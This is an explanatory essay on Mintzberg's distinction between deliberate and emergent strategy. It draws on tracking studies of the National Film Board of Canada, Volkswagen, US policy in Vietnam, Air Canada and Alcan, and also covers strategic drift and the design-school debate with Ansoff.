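# Deliberate and Emergent Strategy: How Far Organizations Act on Their Plans

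## What does it mean for an organization to follow its plan?

A deliberate strategy is a course of action that an organization's leaders intended and the organization then carried out. An emergent strategy is a consistent pattern in an organization's actions that formed without such an intention or despite one. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University in Montreal, drew the distinction in the 1970s, and business schools now teach both as standard terms. The distinction applies to ministries, hospitals and charities as well as companies.

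*Organizations*, a 1960s encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, defines a formal organization by its explicit procedures for coordinating people towards shared objectives. Peter Blau, who wrote the opening part, added that what people in organizations do never fits those procedures exactly, if only because some of the procedures conflict. He also cited the sociologist William Graham Sumner's older distinction between "enacted" institutions, such as a government, which are designed, and "crescive" ones, such as a class structure, which grow out of many people each pursuing their own ends. In practice, design and growth usually act together. Mintzberg later applied much the same distinction to strategy with his terms "deliberate" and "emergent".

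### Plan and pattern

In everyday use, a strategy is a plan made before acting. But when people talk about the strategy of a rival firm whose plans they have never seen, they mean a pattern in its behaviour. Mintzberg (1978), in *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, built a research method on this second meaning by defining strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". He objected that the usual definition led people to assume that any strategy visible afterwards had been planned. With his definition, a researcher can establish the pattern from the record and then ask separately whether anyone intended it. His later work refers to a stream of actions instead, which is slightly better because organizations fail to carry out many of their decisions and also do many things that nobody quite decided to do.

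Five terms follow from the two meanings, and an invented bakery chain illustrates them. Its directors plan to open cafés in city centres and sell frozen dough to supermarkets, and this plan is the *intended* strategy. The cafés open as planned, so they are the *deliberate* part. The frozen dough never gets past a trial, so it is *unrealized*. Meanwhile, one branch manager after another starts delivering lunches to nearby offices, until most branches do it. Head office never asked for the lunches, so they are an *emergent* strategy. The *realized* strategy is everything the chain consistently does, in this case the cafés and the lunches.

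Intended strategy divides into deliberate and unrealized parts, and realized strategy into deliberate and emergent parts. The deliberate part is what the organization both planned and did.

An unplanned act counts as emergent strategy only if it is part of a pattern, so a branch manager who caters a single wedding has departed from the plan without creating an emergent strategy. An emergent strategy can also become deliberate over time. If the directors notice the office lunches and write them into next year's plan, the deliveries are deliberate from then on.

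### The two extremes

Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treated "deliberate" and "emergent" as the ends of a continuum and set out what a pure case at each end would require. A perfectly deliberate strategy has to meet three conditions:

- The organization had precise intentions, detailed enough that nobody could doubt what it wanted before it acted.
- Practically everyone in the organization held those intentions, either as their own or because they accepted them from the leaders.
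- The organization realized the intentions exactly, with no interference from markets, technology or politics. Its surroundings must have been predictable, harmless or under its control.

The bakery's cafés would fail this test even if every one opened. To pass, the plan would have had to fix the sites, menus and opening dates, every manager and baker would have had to go along with it, and no landlord or competitor could have changed an opening date by even a month. The conditions are also hard to meet together, because a more detailed plan contains more that outside events can disrupt and members can disagree about. A vague plan avoids both problems, but it is hard to say what following it would mean.

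At the other end, a perfectly emergent strategy requires consistent action over time with no intention behind it. This is about as rare, because people at work nearly always intend something. Each of the bakery's managers meant to sell lunches, but nobody meant the chain to become a caterer. The lunches are therefore emergent only if we judge them by the directors' intentions rather than the managers'.

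Mintzberg (1979) concluded that almost all strategies are at least partly emergent. This is close to true by definition, because a single unforeseen adjustment is enough to keep a strategy from being fully deliberate. How large the emergent part is remains an empirical question that is much harder to answer.

### Eight types between the extremes

Mintzberg and Waters described eight types of strategy along the continuum. They drew on historical research like the studies Mintzberg reported in *Tracking Strategies*, which usually followed an organization for three or four decades. The types differ mainly in where the intention lies. The table lists them from most deliberate to most emergent.

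| Type | Where the intention lies |
|---|---|
| Planned | In a detailed formal plan that central leaders write and back with budgets and controls |
| Entrepreneurial | In the mind of a single leader, who may never write it down and can revise it at will |
| Ideological | In beliefs that the members share and hold as their own |
| Umbrella | In boundaries or targets that leaders set, within which other people choose what to do |
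| Process | In the leaders' control of hiring, structure and procedure, while others settle the content |
| Unconnected | In one unit or person with loose ties to the rest; the centre has no such intention, or has the opposite one |
| Consensus | In no common intention: members adjust to one another until their actions converge |
| Imposed | Outside the organization, in a government, a parent company or a market that leaves it little choice |

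Umbrella and process strategies don't fit a simple division between planning and drifting. A publishing house owner who decides to print only cookery books but lets the editors pick the titles has an umbrella strategy. An owner who instead hires editors with a certain taste and lets them choose the subject too has a process strategy. Both owners intend the list of books to emerge from other people's choices, and someone who knew their intentions could forecast the general character of the list but few of the titles.

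Whether an unconnected strategy is deliberate depends on which level of the organization one looks at. If a laboratory pursues a line of research that head office never requested, the strategy is deliberate for the laboratory but emergent for the company as a whole. An imposed strategy may also become more deliberate over time, if managers adopt as their own a course they once had no choice about.

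A planned strategy is written down, so researchers can compare it with the record of what the organization did. An entrepreneurial strategy may be just as purposeful without leaving a document to compare. Research that starts from written plans will therefore tend to select organizations with planned strategies, where one would expect actions to match intentions most closely.

### Official and operative goals

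Even written goals may not be the ones that guide people's work. In 1961, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organization's official goals from its operative goals. Official goals are the general purposes found in charters, annual reports and executives' public statements. Operative goals are those reflected in its operating policies, and Perrow argued that one has to examine them to understand how the organization behaves. One can identify them from whom it hires, what it spends money on, and which aim it gives up when two conflict.

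Official goals are often vague because vague goals draw fewer objections. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's description of them as "purposely vague and general" and gives as an example the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care, which hardly anyone objects to. An operative version would lose supporters because it would have to specify where the money comes from and which other goals would go unfunded. Course notes such as the University of North Carolina's *SOCI110 Module 2* say that official goals give an organization legitimacy, while operative goals give its employees direction and a standard for decisions.

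An organization's official statements and effective policies can move far apart, as they did at a general hospital that Perrow studied and then summarized in the encyclopedia entry. Control of the hospital passed from its trustees to its doctors, and later to administrators. Its effective policies changed sharply, but its official statements changed only gradually and did not reveal most of the policy changes. The hospital turned from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, put more weight on research relative to teaching, and began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided doing.

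Operative goals, however, also have a weakness as a standard for judging whether an organization follows its plan. If researchers infer a goal only from behaviour, the behaviour will always match it. A fair test compares the behaviour with evidence from before the action, such as a budget or hiring instructions.

### Two rates

The question of whether an organization followed its plan has two meanings, and each needs its own figure. The follow-through rate is the share of its stated plans that the organization later carried out. The planned share is the share of its actions that it had stated beforehand.

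Suppose a retailer's plan lists ten moves for the coming year, and the retailer makes twelve, six of them from the list. Its follow-through rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its planned share is 6 out of 12, or 50%. The six planned moves it made are the deliberate part of its strategy, and the four it abandoned are unrealized. The other six moves it made are unplanned, and they count as emergent strategy only to the extent that they form a pattern.

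Either rate is misleading on its own, because an organization can raise it by changing its stated plan, without acting any differently. If the retailer had listed only two safe moves and made the same twelve moves, including those two, its follow-through would have been 100% and its planned share 17%. If it had listed fifty possible moves, including all twelve it made, its planned share would have been 100% and its follow-through 24%.

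Both rates also depend on what counts as one move. Suppose one of the six kept moves was to open shops in five German cities, and the retailer opened all five. An analyst could fairly count that as five moves. An analyst could also group the ten stated moves under three broad aims and find that the retailer did something towards each, but also started a repair business that fell under none. If the kept moves were the cheap ones, they would make up a smaller share when measured in money. They might have cost $30 million, as budgeted, when the whole plan allotted $100 million and the year's twelve moves cost $120 million.

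| What is counted | Stated | Done | Stated and done | Follow-through | Planned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 10 | 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| Moves, with each German shop separate | 14 | 16 | 10 | 71% | 63% |
| Broad aims | 3 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Millions of dollars | 100 | 120 | 30 | 30% | 25% |

So the same retailer in the same year can have a follow-through rate anywhere from 30% to 100%, even if everyone counts correctly. Perrow noted this difficulty in the entry by Blau and colleagues, writing that almost any sequence of behaviour "can be cut into small or large pieces". His example was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that moved from polio alone to a variety of diseases. The charity changed its goal if that goal was to fight polio, but it changed only its means if the goal was research on disease.

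A researcher also has to decide whether a planned shop opening counts as done if it happens a year late, and whether to score the original plan or the directors' June revision.

A figure for how much of their strategy organizations realize means very little without a unit. For example, a textbook hosted by the City University of New York credits Mintzberg with the suggestion that organizations realize only 10 to 30% of their intended strategy. Nobody can check that figure or compare it with another without knowing whether it is a share of projects, aims or money, and over how many years.

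### Success and prediction

Neither rate measures success. An organization can fully carry out a bad plan, or prosper after abandoning its plan. Two American associations in the same encyclopedia entry illustrate how weakly fidelity to an aim is linked to survival. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept to its cause after Prohibition collapsed and did not revive its broader welfare work. By the 1960s it appeared to be dying. The Townsend organization, which promoted the interests of older people, shifted from political action to recreation. It was already in decline, and Perrow judged that insisting on ideological purity would have weakened it further.

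A high follow-through rate also doesn't mean that an organization's statements are informative. A chain that has opened about twenty shops a year for a decade might announce twenty more and open them. Its follow-through would be perfect, but anyone who knew its history would have guessed twenty anyway. The announcement lacks predictive value, which is how much knowing a statement improves a forecast based on past action. Researchers can measure this by comparing the error of a forecast made from the record alone with the error of one that also uses the statement.

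Plans can have high predictive value even when follow-through is low. Suppose that 5% of retailers with no shops abroad open one in any given year, but that 40% of those that announce a foreign shop go on to open it. Most of the announced shops never open, but an announcement should still raise an observer's estimate of the chance of an opening from 5% to 40%. Similarly, suppose a firm's openings vary widely from year to year but always equal half the number it announced. Its follow-through rate is only 50%, but an observer who knows this pattern can forecast its openings exactly by halving the number announced.

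## What do decades of records show organizations actually doing?

In 1971 Mintzberg and colleagues at McGill set out to reconstruct what organizations had done over decades, and then to ask how much of it anyone had intended. Strategies can stay the same for so long that working backwards from archives is more practical than observing an organization from the inside, as Mintzberg and McHugh (1985) explained in *Strategy Formation in an Adhocracy*. Mintzberg later collected the results in *Tracking Strategies*, which covers six businesses, two government bodies, an architectural firm, a university and one of its professors.

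### How the group worked

The National Film Board of Canada is a good place to see the method, because films are easy to count and date. The Canadian government founded the Board in 1939 to make films about the country, and by 1975 it had about 950 permanent staff and a budget of 23.5 million Canadian dollars. Mintzberg and McHugh studied it in four steps:

1. They searched film catalogues, annual reports and internal documents for traces of decisions and actions, and sorted these by area, such as film content, staffing and distribution. They also noted outside events and signs of how well the Board was doing.
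2. They put each area in date order on a common time scale and looked for consistencies. A consistency over time was a realized strategy. By lining up all the strategies, they could divide the Board's history into distinct periods.
3. They studied each period closely to explain the main changes, using reports from the time and interviews with people who had been there, some of them for thirty or forty years.
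4. They compared the patterns with what people had intended, and asked what part leaders, outside events and the Board's own structure had played.

A researcher who starts from executives' accounts will tend to find the strategy the executives describe. Mintzberg and McHugh had the patterns on paper before the main interviews, so they could ask about specific changes in specific years. These questions also helped people remember.

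Film content took the most work. The researchers sorted all 2,839 original films that the Board completed between 1939 and 1975 into 37 categories and plotted each category by year. They called five or fewer films a year in a category a "trickle", and they called it a "blip" when output rose by five for a year or two and then fell back to a trickle. Two people independently coded three years of films and agreed almost completely. The full account ran to 383 pages.

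### Strategy without a plan at the Film Board

The Board's managers did not decide what its seventy-five or so films a year would be about. A filmmaker usually had the idea, discussed it with an executive producer and took it to a committee where the filmmakers' elected representatives sat with people from marketing and production. The Film Commissioner, who headed the Board, had to approve the committee's choices and almost always did.

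Patterns still formed in the Board's output. Between 1953 and 1957 it made many more films of 12 to 15 minutes, and then of 26 to 30, to fill slots on the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's new television network. In the mid-1960s it began to make films of over an hour in significant numbers. In his 1987 article *Crafting Strategy*, Mintzberg traced the feature films to a single project that ran unexpectedly long. The Board distributed it through cinemas and learned how to market a feature. Other filmmakers then took up the idea, and the Board ended up with a feature-film strategy it had never decided on.

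The Board did have some plans. Other government departments commissioned a quarter of its films, and its managers attempted some formal planning. The television films also met an obvious demand, so they were probably quite deliberate. The feature films are a clearer case of emergent strategy, since each filmmaker wanted to make a long film but nobody had wanted the Board to become a maker of them.

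### Volkswagenwerk

Mintzberg used the German carmaker Volkswagenwerk, from 1934 to 1974, as one of two cases in his 1978 article. The Nazi government never realized its original intention for the company. In the 1930s it had Ferdinand Porsche design a car that ordinary families could buy for 1,000 Reichsmarks, though each was calculated to cost 2,070 marks to make. War broke out before mass production began, and the factory switched to military equipment, with some 20,000 forced labourers working there.

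Heinrich Nordhoff, who ran Volkswagen from 1948 until 1968, built its business on essentially one model, the Beetle, which the company improved year after year and exported widely. Annual sales passed 100,000 in 1951, and the millionth Volkswagen left the factory in 1955. This strategy was about as deliberate as a strategy can be. Mintzberg calls a strategy like this a "gestalt strategy". *戦略形成のパースペクティブ* ("Perspectives on Strategy Formation"), a review of Mintzberg's work (Fukushima, 2012), describes it as a unique and tightly integrated strategy that a strong leader usually creates when an organization is young.

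In the 1960s Volkswagen added larger cars, but it built them on the Beetle's principles, with an air-cooled engine in the back. It also bought Auto Union, the maker of Audi cars, from Daimler-Benz. Heinrich Nordhoff, the head of Volkswagen, wanted the Auto Union factory largely as extra capacity for Beetles and told its engineers to stop developing new models. Ludwig Kraus, who led development there, designed the Audi 100 in secret. Nordhoff approved the car when he saw it, and it sold well.

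By then the Beetle was ageing. Exchange rates had made it more expensive abroad, and American buyers could get more modern and safer cars elsewhere. According to Volkswagen Group's chronicle, its American subsidiary's sales fell from about 570,000 vehicles in 1970 to just under 486,000 in 1972. New managers then rebuilt the range around front-wheel drive and water-cooled front engines, as in the Audis. The Passat followed in 1973 and the Golf in 1974.

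Volkswagen's strategy in the Beetle years was deliberate. The technology that replaced the Beetle came from a subsidiary whose engineers had defied the head of the company. Using it was an emergent strategy for Volkswagen as a whole until the new managers adopted it, and a deliberate one afterwards. In an early summary of the research, recounted by Fukushima, Mintzberg had described this sequence, in which an organization makes scattered and inconsistent decisions as its old strategy wears out, and later makes one of them the new official strategy.

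### The United States in Vietnam

Mintzberg's other case in the 1978 article was American policy in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973. According to a chronology from the British Association for American Studies, the Truman administration was clearly backing France's war there by May 1950. After the French defeat in 1954, Eisenhower supported a new anti-communist government in the south. Kennedy sent more military advisers. Johnson began bombing the north in 1965 and sent combat troops. By 1968, more than half a million American soldiers were in the country. Nixon then withdrew them, and the last combat troops left in 1973.

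Hardly anyone in Washington in the 1950s intended a land war on that scale. The aim, as far as there was a single one, was to keep South Vietnam out of communist hands with a modest American commitment, while the South Vietnamese did the fighting. From Kennedy's time, Washington also had a doctrine, "flexible response", which meant answering each threat with suitable force instead of relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes officials as supremely confident that they could calibrate their actions to the problem.

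In Vietnam, U.S. presidents added force each time the existing amount proved too small. *Misadventure Revisited* (The Wilson Quarterly, 1983) compares two of these steps. Kennedy raised the number of advisers from 948 in November 1961 to 2,646 in January 1962, and Johnson sent combat troops in 1965. Both wanted to prevent an imminent South Vietnamese collapse, but by 1965 this took far more force. One step could also create the need for another. In March 1965 Johnson sent marines to guard the air base at Da Nang, which the bombing campaign relied on, and within weeks he allowed them to go on the offensive.

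Each of these decisions was deliberate, and officials argued over them at length. But together they formed a largely emergent pattern, and their shared aim, a secure non-communist South Vietnam, remained unrealized.

Mintzberg used what he called bureaucratic momentum to explain why three presidents continued the American commitment in Vietnam. A bureaucracy needs a clear strategy to work from, and once it has one, it may carry it further than its leaders expected. According to the historical chapter *Kennedy and Vietnam*, Kennedy similarly never fundamentally reconsidered the commitment, and enlarged it largely because the United States had already made it. Ignorance is a weaker explanation, because the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the war, contain a good deal of evidence that officials recognized the problems they faced and designed policies to overcome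 them.

However, bureaucratic momentum can be used to explain too much. RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* criticizes a writer named Barnet, who also blamed it for the war, for never defining the bureaucracy, which seemed to include everyone from the White House staff to the international division of the Department of Agriculture. Barnet also treated escalation as inevitable, even from economic aid to military intervention. But the United States gave economic aid to dozens of countries without sending troops, and Kennedy accepted a neutral government in neighbouring Laos. Mintzberg's version is easier to defend because he thought leaders mediate between the bureaucracy's momentum and a changing environment, and so can resist that momentum. This also makes his version harder to prove wrong.

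### Air Canada and Alcan

Air Canada planned much more formally than the Film Board. In *Does Planning Impede Strategic Thinking*, Mintzberg, Brunet and Waters (1986) studied the airline from 1937 to 1976, and Fukushima reports that they saw no major change of direction. One reading is that planning kept the airline's direction stable by elaborating the strategy it already had. Mintzberg came to believe that planners generally work this way, turning an existing strategy into budgets and procedures and rarely creating a new one.

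But Air Canada belonged to the state, and Mintzberg and Waters used it as an example of an imposed strategy. An airline that cannot freely choose its direction will not change it often, whether it plans or not. It may also plan in detail because its business is steady and its aircraft take years to arrive. We can't tell from one company's history which explanation is right.

Researchers outside Mintzberg's group have also tried the method. In *Mintzberg's Emergent and Deliberate Strategies*, Kipping and Cailluet (2011) applied his framework to the European business of Alcan, a Canadian aluminium producer, from its separation from the American company Alcoa in 1928 until Rio Tinto bought it in 2007. Their sources included the company's Montreal archive, annual reports and staff magazine. They concluded that Alcan moved gradually from emergent towards deliberate strategies as its head office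 centralized control, although outside forces still affected its decisions.

Those forces could still disrupt a very deliberate plan. In 1999 Alcan announced a three-way merger with Pechiney of France and Algroup of Switzerland. European competition authorities objected to the inclusion of Pechiney, so Alcan merged with Algroup alone. It bought Pechiney in 2003. An analyst would have judged half the plan unrealized in 2001, but all of it complete, though late, in 2004.

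The Alcan study is a useful independent application of the framework, but it is a weaker test than it may seem. Kipping and Cailluet describe emergent strategies as arising largely in response to external forces, whereas Mintzberg's definition depends on whether anyone intended the pattern. Under his definition, a company that carefully plans its response to a new tariff and carries out the plan is acting deliberately. Part of Alcan's move towards deliberate strategy might therefore be growing independence from governments and cartels. Companies also like to announce strategies in staff magazines, so a researcher with more of these magazines to read for the later decades will probably find more intentions from that period.

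### Long continuity and short bursts of change

Mintzberg concluded from the Volkswagen and Vietnam cases that organizations alternate between periods of continuity and periods of change. In Fukushima's summary of his explanation, the environment changes irregularly, while the people who run daily operations want stability regardless. Leaders mediate between the two. Because any change of strategy disrupts operations, they delay it and then try to finish it quickly. People also tend to ignore gradual changes until these pass some threshold, and then react all at once.

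In this account, bureaucratic momentum comes from three things. An organization has money tied up in plant and equipment that suit the old strategy. Its managers are attached to a course that has worked for years. And if the parts of a strategy fit together tightly, changing one means changing the others. Volkswagen had all three problems with the Beetle.

The pattern differs by type of organization. Mintzberg thought large mass producers resist change longest and then change most drastically, usually under a strong new leader. In creative organizations such as the Film Board, periods of agreement and of experiment are more evenly balanced.

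Fukushima objects that Mintzberg increasingly used "strategy" to mean a broad vision or theme, which by definition changes slowly. If the strategy is "cheap cars for everyone", a carmaker can replace every model and factory without changing it. Mintzberg's study of his own university is an extreme case. According to McGill University's *Henry Mintzberg*, a list of his publications, the university's broad strategy never changed while its details kept changing. One could report this as great stability or as constant change, just as the retailer's follow-through depended on the unit used.

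The objection doesn't dispose of the finding, since Volkswagen's reliance on air-cooled rear engines was quite specific and lasted for decades.

### Strategic drift

An organization that keeps to its course may do very well, as Volkswagen did through the 1950s, but it runs into trouble when its environment changes faster than it does. Gerry Johnson, a British management scholar, used the term strategic drift for what follows, in which the organization makes only small changes within its old assumptions and fits its environment less and less. Johnson developed the idea in the book *Strategic Change and the Management Process* (1987) and the article *Rethinking Incrementalism* (1988), drawing on a long study of a British clothing retailer.

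Johnson's explanation is that managers who have worked together for years share a set of beliefs about their business, which he called the paradigm. These beliefs shape what they notice and how they interpret new information. Stories, routines and the distribution of power in the organization support the paradigm, so challenging it also threatens someone's position.

Suppose the bakery chain sells fewer lunches because office staff have begun to work from home. Managers who are sure their business is feeding offices will see a problem with the sandwiches. They first tighten control of costs and try to sell harder. If that fails, they change the menu and perhaps the delivery hours. Each change is sensible and may help a little, which makes it harder to see that the offices are emptying. The managers question whether their business is feeding offices only when the losses become severe, and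 by then they have less money to respond.

The American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman came to a similar expectation for different reasons. In a 1977 article they listed reasons why organizations find it hard to change even if their managers see the need. These include internal obstacles, such as sunk investment and resistance from groups that would lose by a change, and external ones, such as legal barriers and the loss of legitimacy with customers or funders. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) they added an evolutionary argument. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability requires repeatable routines, which also make an organization hard to change, so the organizations that survive tend to be inert.

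By their definition, an organization is inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes, even if it is reorganizing all the time. They also distinguished core features (stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy) from peripheral features, which are easier to change. Perrow's hospital is consistent with treating stated goals as part of the core, since its official statements changed much more slowly than its policies.

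Organizations may fail to change because their managers don't see the need, as in Johnson's account, or because the managers see it but can't act, as in Hannan and Freeman's. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti partly separated these explanations in their study of Polaroid, *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). Polaroid sold instant cameras cheaply and made its profits on the film. It invested early in digital imaging, which accounted for 42% of its research and development spending by 1989. By 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera, but the company didn't bring a digital camera to market until 1996, when it was one of dozens of sellers.

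Tripsas and Gavetti concluded that Polaroid's technical abilities had adapted but its senior managers' beliefs held it back. The managers were convinced that customers wanted a printed photograph and that profit came from selling something customers had to keep buying. A digital camera that used no film made little sense to them as a business, so they gave it less support than ideas that combined digital capture with an instant print.

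Polaroid's case is good evidence that an organization can drift while spending heavily on the right technology. Anyone judging by its research budget alone would have expected it to move into digital cameras years before it did. It is less clear that its managers were foolish, because digital cameras turned out to be a much poorer business than film, and Polaroid might have gone bankrupt in 2001 even if it had launched a digital camera in 1992.

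### Does past action forecast better than a new plan?

If strategies last for years and change in bursts, predicting that an organization will continue as before should usually be correct. Suppose an organization changes direction in four years out of forty. Predicting "no change" every year would be right 90% of the time. If its leaders announce a new direction in ten of the forty years, including the four when it changes, predicting change only when they announce it would be wrong in six years and right 85% of the time.

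That comparison slightly understates the value of the announcements. Like the retailers' announcements of foreign shops, they are informative even though most are not carried out. Each one raises the chance of a change from 10% to 40%. Someone who always predicts continuity also misses all four changes, which are usually what one wants to foresee.

During the Vietnam War, Washington's past behavior was sometimes a better guide to what it would do than its announcements, and sometimes a worse one. In the 1964 election campaign, Johnson said that he would not send Americans to do the fighting that Asians ought to do for themselves. But Washington had increased its help whenever South Vietnam seemed about to fall, and that pattern was a better guide to 1965 than his statement. In June 1969, Nixon announced the withdrawal of 25,000 troops. Troop numbers had been growing until then, but those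 troops left and more followed, so the announcement was the better guide.

These two examples suggest what to look for when judging whether a plan will be carried out, although they are easy to pick with hindsight and Mintzberg's group did not design its studies to test predictions. Nixon was a new leader, had inherited a policy that was plainly failing, and attached a number and a date to the first step. Johnson was defending an existing policy during an election. If Mintzberg is right that large bureaucracies change direction mainly under new leaders, a new plan should get more weight when it comes from a new leader. Sometimes the action comes before the plan. Intel had shifted most of its production away from memory chips before its executives decided to leave that business.

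### How far to trust the tracking studies

The organizations in these studies are not a random sample. Fukushima lists eleven cases the group had taken up by 1983, and nine are Canadian, including Mintzberg's own university. The researchers needed good archives and several decades of history. Organizations that failed young, perhaps because they changed course too often or not at all, have neither. The studies can therefore show that long continuity and emergent strategy occur and how they come about, but not how common either is.

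Some of the blips in the Film Board's output could also easily be due to chance. The Board made about 77 films a year on average, or roughly two for each of the 37 categories. If every film had fallen into a category at random, a category would have had about a 0.55% chance of reaching seven or more films in any given year, at least five above its usual two. With 37 categories over 37 years, there were 1,369 opportunities for such a jump, so we should expect seven or eight with no strategy behind them.

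Longer patterns are much less likely to arise by chance. The probability that a particular category would reach seven films three years in a row is less than one in a million. Chance might therefore explain a theme that lasted a year, but it is a poor explanation for one that lasted ten. The real categories were unequal in size, so the exact figures would differ.

The agreement between the two coders does not solve this problem, because it shows only that people can tell a film about farming from one about the navy. The conclusions depend on whether two researchers working alone would divide the Board's history into the same periods and name the same strategies.

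The studies are a better guide to what organizations did than to how much of it was deliberate, because the evidence on intentions is the weakest. Mintzberg and McHugh acknowledged that stated intentions can hide the real ones, and that even detailed plans may be fantasies or tricks to mislead competitors. The leaders' intentions may also differ from the organization's. Interviews can fill some gaps, but executives misremember their own strategies. A strategy may also look emergent only because nobody wrote the intention down or kept the document.

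### Is "emergent strategy" a useful term?

Bakir and Todorovic (2010), in *A Hermeneutic Reading into "What Strategy is"*, argue that the notion of emergent strategy is dispensable. They see a strategy as a means to an end, or as one executive director told them, "what one does to get to where one wants to be". A pattern that nobody intended is, in their view, an outcome rather than a means. They think that calling it a strategy obscures the role of managers, who act on purpose.

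They reached this view by interpreting other scholars' texts, and they acknowledge that the distinction between strategies and unintended outcomes was among the prejudices they brought to the reading. Their argument is therefore about how best to use a word, and it does not change the historical findings.

Mintzberg and McHugh had already defended using "strategy" for a pattern of actions, whether or not anyone intended it. One of their reasons was that real strategies nearly always mix intention with accident, so both ends of the range deserve the same name. This is not very convincing, because hot and cold are also ends of a range and it is useful to have a word for each. They also pointed to the way people talk about a rival's strategy, which is a better argument because an outsider needs a name for the pattern before knowing whether anybody intended it.

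If "strategy" covers only what people intend, then each long film at the Film Board was part of its maker's strategy, but, awkwardly, the Board had no feature-film strategy until its managers noticed the films and approved of them, even if it went on making the same ones. Apart from that, calling the pattern an "unplanned pattern" instead would lose nothing important.

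## Is strategy designed in advance or learned by acting?

In his tracking studies, Mintzberg examined how organizations had arrived at their strategies. Most business teaching of the time prescribed working out a strategy first and carrying it out afterwards. In *The design school*, Mintzberg (1990) argued that this view lay behind almost all the advice in the field, and he questioned the view's basic premises. Igor Ansoff, the best-known advocate of corporate planning, replied in 1991, and Mintzberg answered him the same year.

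The dispute affects how much an outsider can learn from an organization's plan. If organizations can design a good strategy in advance, their plans should be a fair guide to what they will do. But if they have to find out what works by trying things, an early plan is mostly a guess and will often turn out wrong, even when it is sincere.

### The design school

The design school took shape at Harvard Business School, where a group of professors published the textbook *Business Policy* in 1965. Kenneth Andrews wrote its explanatory text, and most of the other pages were case studies. Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel (2020), in *Strategy Safari*, describe the method roughly as follows:

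1. Managers assess the threats and opportunities outside the organization and its own strengths and weaknesses. Business schools still teach this step as "SWOT" analysis.
2. They devise several strategies that would match the organization's strengths to its opportunities, and choose the best.
3. The chief executive states the chosen strategy in simple terms.
4. The organization implements it, changing its structure where necessary.

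The bakery chain's directors would follow this method by first noting that their bread was good and that city centres lacked decent places for lunch. They would compare cafés with a few alternatives, announce the cafés, and then hire people to run them.

Andrews saw choosing a strategy as a creative act of judgment, and thought the chief executive had to tailor the strategy to the company. He listed twelve steps for implementing a strategy but said little about how to think of one. Richard Rumelt, who trained at Harvard, later proposed four tests that managers can apply to a strategy before anyone acts on it: whether its goals are consistent, whether it suits a changing environment, whether it gives the company an advantage and whether the company has the resources to carry it out.

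Ansoff's *Corporate Strategy*, also published in 1965, drew on his experience at the aircraft maker Lockheed. He and the planning writers who followed him kept Andrews's sequence but made it much more formal. Staff planners broke it into steps with checklists, numerical objectives, budgets and operating programmes. General Electric's planning cycle in 1980 ran from 3 January to 6 December. The chief executive remained responsible in principle, but one publication advised planners to involve top managers only at key points. In one steel company, this meant four days a year.

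Andrews disliked this kind of planning. In an interview published by Puyt and Antoniou (2026) in *Perspectives in Strategy*, Mintzberg called Andrews a heavy critic of it. But Andrews and Ansoff agreed that managers should think before the organization acts, so most of Mintzberg's objections apply to both.

### Mintzberg's objections

One objection to designing strategy in advance is that organizations cannot know their strengths until they test them. Steinberg's, a Canadian supermarket chain that Mintzberg and Waters had studied, opened discount stores, which seemed close to its existing business, and fast-food restaurants, which did not. The discount stores did badly and the restaurants did well. In hindsight, the restaurants were more like the supermarkets, because both moved simple perishable goods quickly through an efficient supply chain, while discount stores had to deal with styling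 and obsolescence. The case shows that experienced managers can misjudge what they are good at. It doesn't prove that analysis was useless, since somebody could in principle have foreseen the difference.

Mintzberg also disputed Andrews's view that a company should settle its strategy before its structure. An existing organization can't start afresh, because its abilities are part of its structure. Volkswagen, for example, could switch to front-wheel drive partly because its Audi engineers already knew how to build such cars. Mintzberg compared strategy and structure to the two feet in walking, each following the other.

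His third complaint was that stating a strategy makes it harder to abandon. He cited the psychologist Charles Kiesler's evidence that merely having people talk about what they were going to do anyway made them resist changing it later. If this holds for organizations, announcing a plan makes them more likely to follow it, whether or not it is any good. Mintzberg and colleagues accept that leaders often have to state a strategy to coordinate people or win support, but they object to doing so while managers are still unsure what will work.

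Mintzberg objected mainly to separating thinking from acting. The separation works only if information reaches the top without much distortion and the world stays stable, or at least predictable, long enough for the strategy to remain valid. The people who carry out a strategy may be the first to see that it is failing. In a complex or unstable environment, Mintzberg thought, either the person who forms the strategy has to carry it out, as an entrepreneur does, or the people who carry it out have to help form it, as the filmmakers did at the National Film Board.

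Formal analysis may also have little effect on what a company does next. Hill and Westbrook surveyed fifty companies in 1997 and found that more than twenty had done a SWOT analysis, but none had used the results in the later stages of making strategy. This is evidence against SWOT as companies practised it, though Andrews could have replied that they had skipped his remaining steps.

The Vietnam War is a less convincing example. Mintzberg and colleagues quote Robert McNamara, a Harvard MBA and Secretary of Defense, who wanted to settle foreign policy first, then form a military strategy to carry it out, then build the forces. They blame this approach for the devastating results. But in Mintzberg's own 1978 account, the US government escalated the war step by step, which makes Vietnam at least as much a warning against improvising.

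Although Mintzberg criticized design, he thought it could work if one person could grasp all the relevant information, knew the organization intimately, faced a fairly stable or predictable situation, and led people who were willing and able to carry out a central strategy. New organizations sometimes meet these conditions, as do established ones entering a calmer period after an upheaval.

### Ansoff's reply

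In his 1991 critique, Ansoff described himself as a 40-year card-carrying member of one of the schools that Mintzberg had confined to obscurity. He complained, fairly, that Mintzberg had asserted a great deal and proved little. Mintzberg's rejoinder, *Learning 1, Planning 0*, didn't really answer this complaint, because it relied on another single case, Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market. Although a single case can refute the claim that successful strategies are always designed in advance, it can't establish how often learning works better.

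The evidence for planning was not much stronger. Peter Lorange's 1979 review of the empirical research on formal planning cited fewer than thirty studies, many of them questionnaires sent from a distance.

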